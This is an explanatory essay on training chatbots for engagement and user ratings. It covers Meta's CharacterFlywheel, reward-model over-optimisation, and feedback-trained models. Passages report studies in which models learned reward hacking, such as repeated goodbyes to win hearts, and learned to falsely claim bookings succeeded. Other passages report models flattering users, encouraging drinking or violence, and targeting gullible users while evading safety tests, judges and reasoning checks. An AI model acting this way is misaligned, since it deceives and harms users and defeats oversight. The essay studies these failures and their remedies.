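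Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Using a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error of 2.5 points, while using one that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones. Delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

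### From conversations to a new version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built them on Llama 3.1 70B, its general-purpose model. It tested the first seven mainly inside the company, opened the product to the public on 29 July 2024, and deployed eight more versions by April 2025.

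Each cycle started with conversations from the version then in use. Software removed near-duplicates and conversations that failed privacy or safety checks. The team then adjusted the sample so that at least 10% came from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplied more than 3%. Without the 3% cap, a few popular characters could have dominated the training.

Trained annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. In separate chats, they mildly provoked the characters to see whether they would stay in role. The team left out some pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to score replies higher just for being longer or having more emojis.

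Meta trained two reward models on the annotators' choices. One scored each reply separately, and the other compared two replies and predicted which one people would prefer. Smaller models predicted what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes.

Annotators often disagreed about what was engaging. In one experiment, three people judged every pair. Training raised the first reward model's agreement with a randomly chosen annotator from 59% to only 60% overall, but from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Training on one randomly chosen opinion per pair worked as well as training only on unanimous pairs, so for such a subjective judgement, extra opinions are more useful in the test set than in the training data.

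The team prepared training examples by rejection sampling. A model wrote several replies to a user's message, the reward model scored them, and the team kept the best one if its score was high enough. Some of these replies came from a model with 405 billion weights, which Meta did not deploy because it was less efficient to run. The team then fine-tuned the smaller model on the chosen replies, safety examples and some of Llama's original training data. To address urgent faults in safety and style, the team used a short round of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

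The team used reinforcement learning last, training the model only on its next reply to each stored conversation. This is simpler than simulating a whole conversation, but the score can't reflect how the reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

The team wanted to train the model on conversations that were difficult for it, and at first chose those with the lowest average scores. However, the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations regardless of difficulty, so role-play and romantic chats were four times as common in the sample as they should have been. The team then switched to conversations where the scores of several possible replies varied most.

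Candidate versions then went through offline tests, which included general benchmarks, comparisons with the previous version, and checks for faults such as a preachy tone. The last step was a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judged these tests by two measures. Engagement breadth is how regularly people use the chatbots:

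Breadth = (1/*n*) · Σ *Yᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of users in the group, and *Yᵢ* is the share of test days on which user *i* was active. Someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7, or about 0.43, and someone who never chats contributes 0.

Engagement depth is how much people use the chatbots, counting only those who use them at all:

Depth = Σ *Sᵢ* / Σ *Aᵢ*

*Sᵢ* is the user's total activity during the week, such as the number of messages sent. *Aᵢ* is 1 if the user was active that week and 0 otherwise. For both measures, the lift is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old version's.

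Depth can rise even if nobody uses the chatbots more. Suppose 100 people send 10 messages each in a week and another 100 send 50 each, so depth is 30. If a new version drives away half of the light users, depth rises 22% to 5,500 / 150 = 36.7. Breadth would fall, so evaluators need to read the two measures together.

A lift is a ratio of two averages, *T* for the new version and *C* for the old one, and both are uncertain. To find the margin of error, the team used a method that Fieller published in 1954. It keeps every ratio *r* that satisfies

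|*T* − *rC*| ≤ 1.96 · √(σ²_T + *r*²σ²_C)

where σ_T and σ_C are the standard errors of the two averages. If a ratio of 1, meaning no change, is among those kept, the result is not statistically significant.

### Eight versions in public

The table gives the lifts with their approximate margins of error. The last two columns show how often the first reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on conversations from the public and on internal ones. The internal conversations came from people such as Meta's researchers and contractors.

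| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
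| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These two largest gains came from different versions. Six versions improved on both measures, but only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both.

Some of the improvement came from a new feature in version 9 that let users ask characters for pictures. In an A/B test, the feature raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which accounts for nearly all of version 9's gain. In version 10, the model began to add pictures without being asked.

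The characters also got better at staying in role. An LLM judge found that they violated their instructions in 26.6% of cases in version 2 and 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of tests, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The published figures for needless refusals to the public are harder to interpret, because the main text reports a fall from over 20% to under 5%, while the appendix lists 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15.

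The training weakened some of the model's general abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model. By version 14, the MATH score had partly recovered to 58.7%, but the MBPP score had fallen further to 55.8%. A person chatting with a fictional character may never notice these losses, but the same training would be a poor choice for a coding assistant.

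### What went wrong with version 12

The reward model had overestimated the improvements from the start. Before the launch, people compared each version with its predecessor and preferred the new one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored the new one higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

The reward model scored version 12's new replies to the public higher in 70.7% of cases, the highest rate of any version, but active users engaged 2.9% less and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which training raises a score so far that it no longer reflects the real goal. The model had learned to write replies unlike those the annotators had judged, and the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable.

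The reward model preferred the old version in more than half of the internal conversations, which was a warning sign. The second reward model's results showed no such sign. It preferred version 12 in 66.8% of the public conversations, probably because it had been trained on the same kind of data as the first.

Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. It also watches for a large gap between public and internal conversations. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public conversations and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well.

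The gap looks like the better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But one failure is weak evidence for either rule, and another company's reward model could become unreliable at a different point.

### Why Meta didn't reward thumbs-ups

Meta had millions of reactions from users, which cost nothing to collect and came from the people it wanted to please. The models that predicted whether a user would send another message or give a thumbs-up also tended to agree with the annotators' reward model about which version was better. The team still decided against using these models as rewards in reinforcement learning, because it had found four biases.

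First, ratings come late in a conversation. Someone who asks for help with a poem may ignore the chatbot's useful question about who the poem is for, then give the finished poem a thumbs-up. Training a model on these ratings favors long answers over the questions that would have improved them.

People also tend to give ratings at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. Flattery and farewells therefore score higher on predicted thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues compare this with the flattery that users noticed in ChatGPT.

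The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies with how people use the chatbot. If romantic role-play gets more thumbs-ups than requests for pictures, a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning anything about the quality of the reply.

Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier turns, so a person who has been laughing for ten minutes may give a thumbs-up to a dull joke. The model then gives too much weight to how cheerful the conversation already was and too little to the latest reply.

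After these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta used the predictions only as additional scores when choosing examples for rejection sampling. A biased score can do less damage there, because it only helps to select from replies already written. In reinforcement learning, training keeps changing the model's replies to raise the score, as another Meta team found in a separate experiment with heart reactions.

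### Habits that feed themselves

A chatbot may develop a habit even when the reward model has no bias towards it. The team suspected that the chatbots were picking up emojis from the conversations used in training, so it removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

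Nie and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating earlier turns in the conversation, which still contained emojis. This creates another feedback loop, because a chatbot's emojis end up in the stored conversations that train the next version. The reward model may also have contributed by favouring an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis. To fix this, Meta cleaned up both the stored conversations and the reward model's input. Similar cleaning reduced stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60%.

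Other faults needed new judgements from people. The chatbots often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model preferred English replies. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this, and failures fell from 75% to 1.5%. On a separate measure, however, version 15 matched the user's language in only 86% of Hindi conversations.

The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that month with 61% accuracy. On batches from October, November and December, its accuracy was 50% to 51%, about chance. On stored conversations, its accuracy fell from 73% to between 56% and 58%. After retraining with the December data, the reward model reached 67% on that month's live chats and 74% on its stored conversations.

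The stored conversations also go out of date. In one A/B test, training on conversations from the latest version instead of earlier ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. A team that wants to copy Meta's loop therefore has to pay for new annotations in every cycle, and it can't rely on a reward model from an earlier cycle to score current replies.

### What a week of engagement leaves out

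If the lifts from all eight tests compounded, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The real effect of the models was probably smaller, since combining the gains from separate tests tends to exaggerate the total. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the models did not cause all of the growth in engagement over this period, and they don't report a holdout group.

A larger problem is the goal itself. The paper describes the product as a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but the A/B tests measure none of these directly. Breadth and depth go up whether people who return every day are enjoying themselves, which is reasonable for an entertainment company to want, or are lonely and finding it harder to stop.

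*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of AI companions over time. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being later (−0.03, p = 0.025). There was no direct link between use at the start and later well-being. The study controlled for how people felt at the start, but some may have turned to chatbots because their lives got worse during the study. There is also evidence in favour of companions, such as a 2025 article by De Freitas and colleagues, *AI companions reduce loneliness*, which Nie and colleagues cite.

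*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a chatbot which is always available and never needs anything in return can gradually displace friends and therapy. It criticises companies that describe dependence as misuse while keeping the designs that encourage it. Meta could test for this displacement among its own users by keeping a holdout group on the old version and asking people on both versions how lonely they feel and how often they see friends.

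The published safety figures are also one-sided. Nie and colleagues describe automatic filters, human review and adversarial testing before each release. They give the rate of needless refusals for every version, but no rate of harmful replies. The chatbots became more willing to answer, but readers can't tell whether they also answered more requests they should have refused.

### Reporting on the chatbots' conduct

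Journalists and court cases have provided some of the missing evidence. According to a later summary carried by LexisNexis, the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play regardless of the user's age, and that some played sexualised underage characters.

Four months later, Reuters published two investigations. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and was often confused. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. It flirted with him, told him repeatedly that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet it, fell on the way to the train and died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on his death. Nothing published shows that a CharacterFlywheel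 model wrote those messages.

The conversation still illustrates the problem with the metric. Wongbandue kept answering, so a model that predicts whether users will write again would have rated many of the replies as successes. At one point he suggested they wait and meet first, and the chatbot proposed a visit that weekend.

Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. They did not require chatbots to give accurate information or bar them from claiming to be real people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. The second investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, reports that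 he also acknowledged inconsistent enforcement. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults.

These rules matter to the feedback loop because they set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable in training. A safety filter based on such rules will let through whatever they permit. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

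A lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made more internal documents public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg approved access for minors to AI companions, although safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The version of the story carried by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, quotes messages from March 2024 in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that managers refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had also warned that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

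Stone replied that the documents were selective and did not support the state's case. He said they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. In April, Meta told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced 13 safety measures in the past year, though the lawsuit and this reply concern its social networks as well as its chatbots.

Meta has since added some of the controls its staff had asked for. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it began letting parents see the topics their children discuss in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Because both measures rely on parents, neither would protect a confused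 adult like Wongbandue.

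## What goes wrong when one signal becomes the target

Version 12 of Meta's social chatbots showed the largest gain of any version in reward model scores, yet active users engaged less. This kind of failure illustrates Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people rely on them for control.

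For example, if a training loop rewarded the travel assistant for bookings that users left unchanged, the assistant might learn to discourage changes without getting any more dates right.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four forms of the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. In the same way, the reply with the highest score is usually good but also lucky. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then

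expected quality = average + (score − average) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When the noise in a score varies as much as the quality it measures, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Developers who select high-scoring replies still improve quality, but by less than the increase in score.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation pushes replies outside the range in which the measure worked. Suppose people prefer three-sentence replies to one-sentence ones, and the reward model learns that longer is better. Training may then produce twenty-paragraph replies, which nobody wanted and which were not in the reward model's training data.

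In *causal* failure, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. Satisfied travellers often write "thank you", but an assistant that asks travellers to write it does not improve their trips.

*Adversarial* failure occurs when someone manipulates the measure for their own ends. People can submit ratings in bad faith to steer a model, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small number of such ratings from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information in its replies.

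El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how extreme the measure's errors can get. If a reward model occasionally overrates a terrible reply by a huge amount, a longer search for high scores is more likely to find that reply.

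### A curve that rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise replies against a reward model before the replies get worse. Having people judge replies at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

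One of their methods was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* replies and software keeps the one with the highest score. Chai's app did this with four replies. To express how hard the selection pushes, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the resulting distribution of replies differs from the original model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and for best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed the curve

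R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement turns into harm. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10:

| Replies to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 10^44 | 10 | 0 |

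With these illustrative values, nobody could generate enough replies to reach the peak. A poorer reward model has a larger β, so the peak comes much sooner. At β = 0.25 it is at *d* = 2, or about 150 replies, and the reward there is only 1. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the reward models got larger. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

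Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with the formula R = *d*(α − β log *d*). It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

Noise alone can't explain the fall, because regressional failure only makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. Their experiment also leaves out one source of error, the difference between people's ratings and what is good for them. A model supplied the true reward, so the curve shows only how the scores of two models diverge.

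### What later experiments changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for urgent faults, and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts were used as the true reward. Correcting for the length of replies didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the rise and fall of the true reward is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*.

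No single distance from the starting model is safe for every model, so a developer can't rely on a limit borrowed from another one. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion weights over-optimised severely at divergences where a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but not a clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a reference model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest true reward a team can reach grows very slowly, roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises that maximum by only about 40%, and each doubling of the data justifies only 0.69 more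 units of divergence.

The exact formula is less certain than the slow change with *M*. For the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation and log *M* explained 99.0%. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences, and they only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training one.

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test can also backfire. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference model on stories written by people. But when both kinds of judge were used to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the same reference model.

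With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose reasoning judge had received no special training. Larger judges generally gave better results, even when they were larger than the writer.

This may not mean that reasoning is bad for judges. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, the reference model was an immediate judge, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. More generally, a judge can be good at rating ordinary replies but poor at rating the unusual ones that training produces, as version 12 also illustrates.

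### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta made a real user signal the target. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart.

The team first scored ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the results with live A/B tests. The predicted and actual rates of hearts had a correlation of 0.95. This showed that the reward model worked as a measure, but none of the ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts. Under Goodhart's law, the reward model may become a less reliable measure once it is used as a target.

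The team then trained three otherwise identical versions. All of them had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. An A/B test gave each version at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

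Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Both new versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

The cause was in the training data. Hearts, like the thumbs-ups on Meta's social chatbots, often come at the end of a conversation, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. A pleasant conversation leads to both the heart and the goodbye, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't make the conversation more pleasant. Per million replies, the version with the highest weight received about 280 more hearts and used "bye" about 20,800 more times.

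Han and colleagues report p = 0.034 for the 9.7% rise, but this overstates its certainty because they treat every prompt as independent evidence. With a design effect of 1.9, as in the travel team's example, p would be about 0.12. The 28% rise is large enough to remain significant after such a correction.

Meta had picked hearts because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. The correlation may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the increase from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies would, by the same regression, raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. A chatbot that ends conversations early could easily cancel that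 out. The published A/B test results cover hearts but not retention, which the researchers suggest as a signal for future work.

### Learning whom to deceive

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' ratings could lead to serious harm. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and used other models to simulate the users. In each round, they collected new conversations, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them.

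In one of the four settings tested, which was much like the travel team's, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In a second setting, people asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks. When users asked about politics, it agreed with them however extreme their views were. In the last setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to drink, steal or become violent, and the model learned to give it. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

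The therapy experiment was repeated with two kinds of user, because it seems unlikely that everybody would reward such advice. Most users gave sensible ratings, and a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. The conversations also contained hints about the user's character, such as gullibility or independence. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while treating the others properly. The effect did not depend on describing these users as gullible.

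The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all. These tests missed the change because they don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Reading real conversations would work better in this case, since a random sample of 100 therapy conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one targeted user.

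Reading the model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable way to catch the harmful advice either. When the researchers asked the model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user.

### Do simulated users prove anything?

An obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. If they tell a simulated drinker to reward encouragement, a model will unsurprisingly learn to encourage drinking. The researchers concede that the setting where the model advises on harmful choices is unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoy the results of making those choices.

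Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a few real users who give ratings of this kind. People like validation, judge a reply before its effects appear, and can't see everything the system does. Testing the therapy setting on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training taught models to mislead the real people who judged their answers to factual and programming questions. Deceiving paid judges should be harder than deceiving users, because the model usually has no information about the judge.

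This reply gives good reason to think such users exist, and *Who's in Charge?* supports it with evidence from real ratings of Claude. The reply is less convincing about how easily a model would find these users, because real ratings are rare and inconsistent, whereas the simulated ratings followed instructions. The experiments show that the incentive exists and that a fairly small model can act on it, but not how often this happens in a real product.

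Two later studies, also with simulated users, looked at what determines the outcome. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights in three of the same settings. Half of the users were open to manipulation, and they measured how much more harm a model did to that half than to the other half.

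Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (correlation with size −0.84) but more in the personal advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings. To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results came close to the therapy pattern only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also more readily notice and exploit a user's subtle wish for approval.

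Most of the seven safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test predicted it in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting. The models' first replies didn't predict later harm either. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no sign of the problem at first but ended up worse than two smaller ones.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* what happens if the model can't tell what a user wants. They trained a model to comfort simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's members had blamed half of the posters.

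The original model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the training raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did not clearly limit the increase. The rate rose by an average of 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 for those who made no request.

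The model could still distinguish the two groups of posters as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with anyone. When the researchers stated during training what each user wanted, the model behaved more like the one in the 2024 experiments. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with other users.

If the system has a memory or a user profile, training may therefore teach the model to target flattery at the people who reward it. Without that information, everyone may get some of the flattery that a minority wanted. Common tests of sycophancy and empathy also did not detect this change. The experiments mainly used one family of small models, but the researchers could also assess six publicly released models trained for empathy. Five of them sided more often than their originals with posters who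 were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differed from their originals in other ways too, so the mix of users may not explain the result.

### Stopping sooner and measuring again

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop training before the true reward peaks. To keep training from going too far, developers often penalise divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The true reward depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty did not raise it at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

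To stop training at the right time, a team needs a second measure that training doesn't optimise. For the travel team, this could be a small set of conversations that people label regularly. If the reward rises while the number of correct bookings falls, the team goes back to an earlier version.

A team can also train a new reward model on fresh judgements, as Meta did for its social chatbots. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning in *k* rounds instead of one:

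gain = β · *d* · log *k*

With β = 0.1 and *d* = 10, four rounds would add about 1.4 to the true reward, and doubling to eight would add another 0.7. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink each round. New judgements also don't help if people make the same mistake every time, such as rating a booking before they notice the wrong date.

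### Several rewards, with limits

Meta's heart experiment had separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, but they didn't prevent the goodbyes. Lowering the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated farewells, and the researchers found such adjustments an effective way to limit reward hacking. But the lower weight still produced over 60% of the increase in replies with "bye" seen at the higher weight, and only about a third of the increase in hearts.

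Weighted sums let a high score on one measure pay for a low score on another. Suppose a team adds 0.7 times a reply's helpfulness to 0.3 times its predicted hearts. A cheerful goodbye that loses 1 point of helpfulness and gains 3 points for hearts comes out ahead by

0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2

A constraint would count the heart score only if the reply reached a minimum level of helpfulness, so hearts could not make up for an unhelpful goodbye. The chatbot could still say goodbye to somebody who was leaving. Han and colleagues proposed such a rule but did not test it. The rule would depend on a second reward model, which training can also exploit, and would give the chatbot no reason to be more helpful than the minimum.

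Penalties aimed at a particular fault have worked poorly so far. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise their model for siding with users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour. The results varied between training runs, and some runs made the problem worse. Changing the mix of users had a much more consistent effect, since a model trained without validation-seekers hardly changed. A company can't easily identify these people among its real users, but it can check what share of its training conversations reward agreement. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, adding simulated users who reward being challenged.

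### Filters and safety training

Another option is to use an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, giving it a general question about harm, a written list of principles or a five-point scale. In one variant, they also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

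In the booking setting, the judge changed the kind of harm. It caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by remarking on the weather in New York. Such a remark looks harmless to a judge and avoids the error message just as well. Even in settings where the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, the model learned from the borderline ones it missed.

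Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped even less. The therapy chatbot kept most of its harmful behaviour when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on the standard tests still improved, so a team that relied on those tests would have thought this had worked.

Eshuijs and colleagues report more favourable results for safety training done before reinforcement learning. In the therapy setting, two models with 7 billion weights and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models with 7 billion weights did little harm. Safety training makes harmful replies rare, and reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces.

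The training method may explain why this protection failed in 2024. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations per round, so a single harmful reply could have a large influence. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a rare reply had fewer chances to appear. Safety training is therefore a partial defence, and a method that searches more replies for high ratings is more likely to overcome it.

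### Ratings after the consequences

All of these remedies leave the rating unchanged. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when people give it. In its example, a shopping assistant knows the features of three products, but the customer can't see those features. If customers rate the conversation immediately, the assistant can earn a good rating by claiming that a television has the 8K screen they asked for, whether or not it does. The rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant influences that expectation.

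In one method, a model simulates the customer's purchase and what happens next before the customer rates the assistant. The simulation uses the real list of features, not the assistant's claims, so the assistant no longer gets a better rating for a false promise. During training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet and could ask about features and prices. They rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

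| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test on them would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

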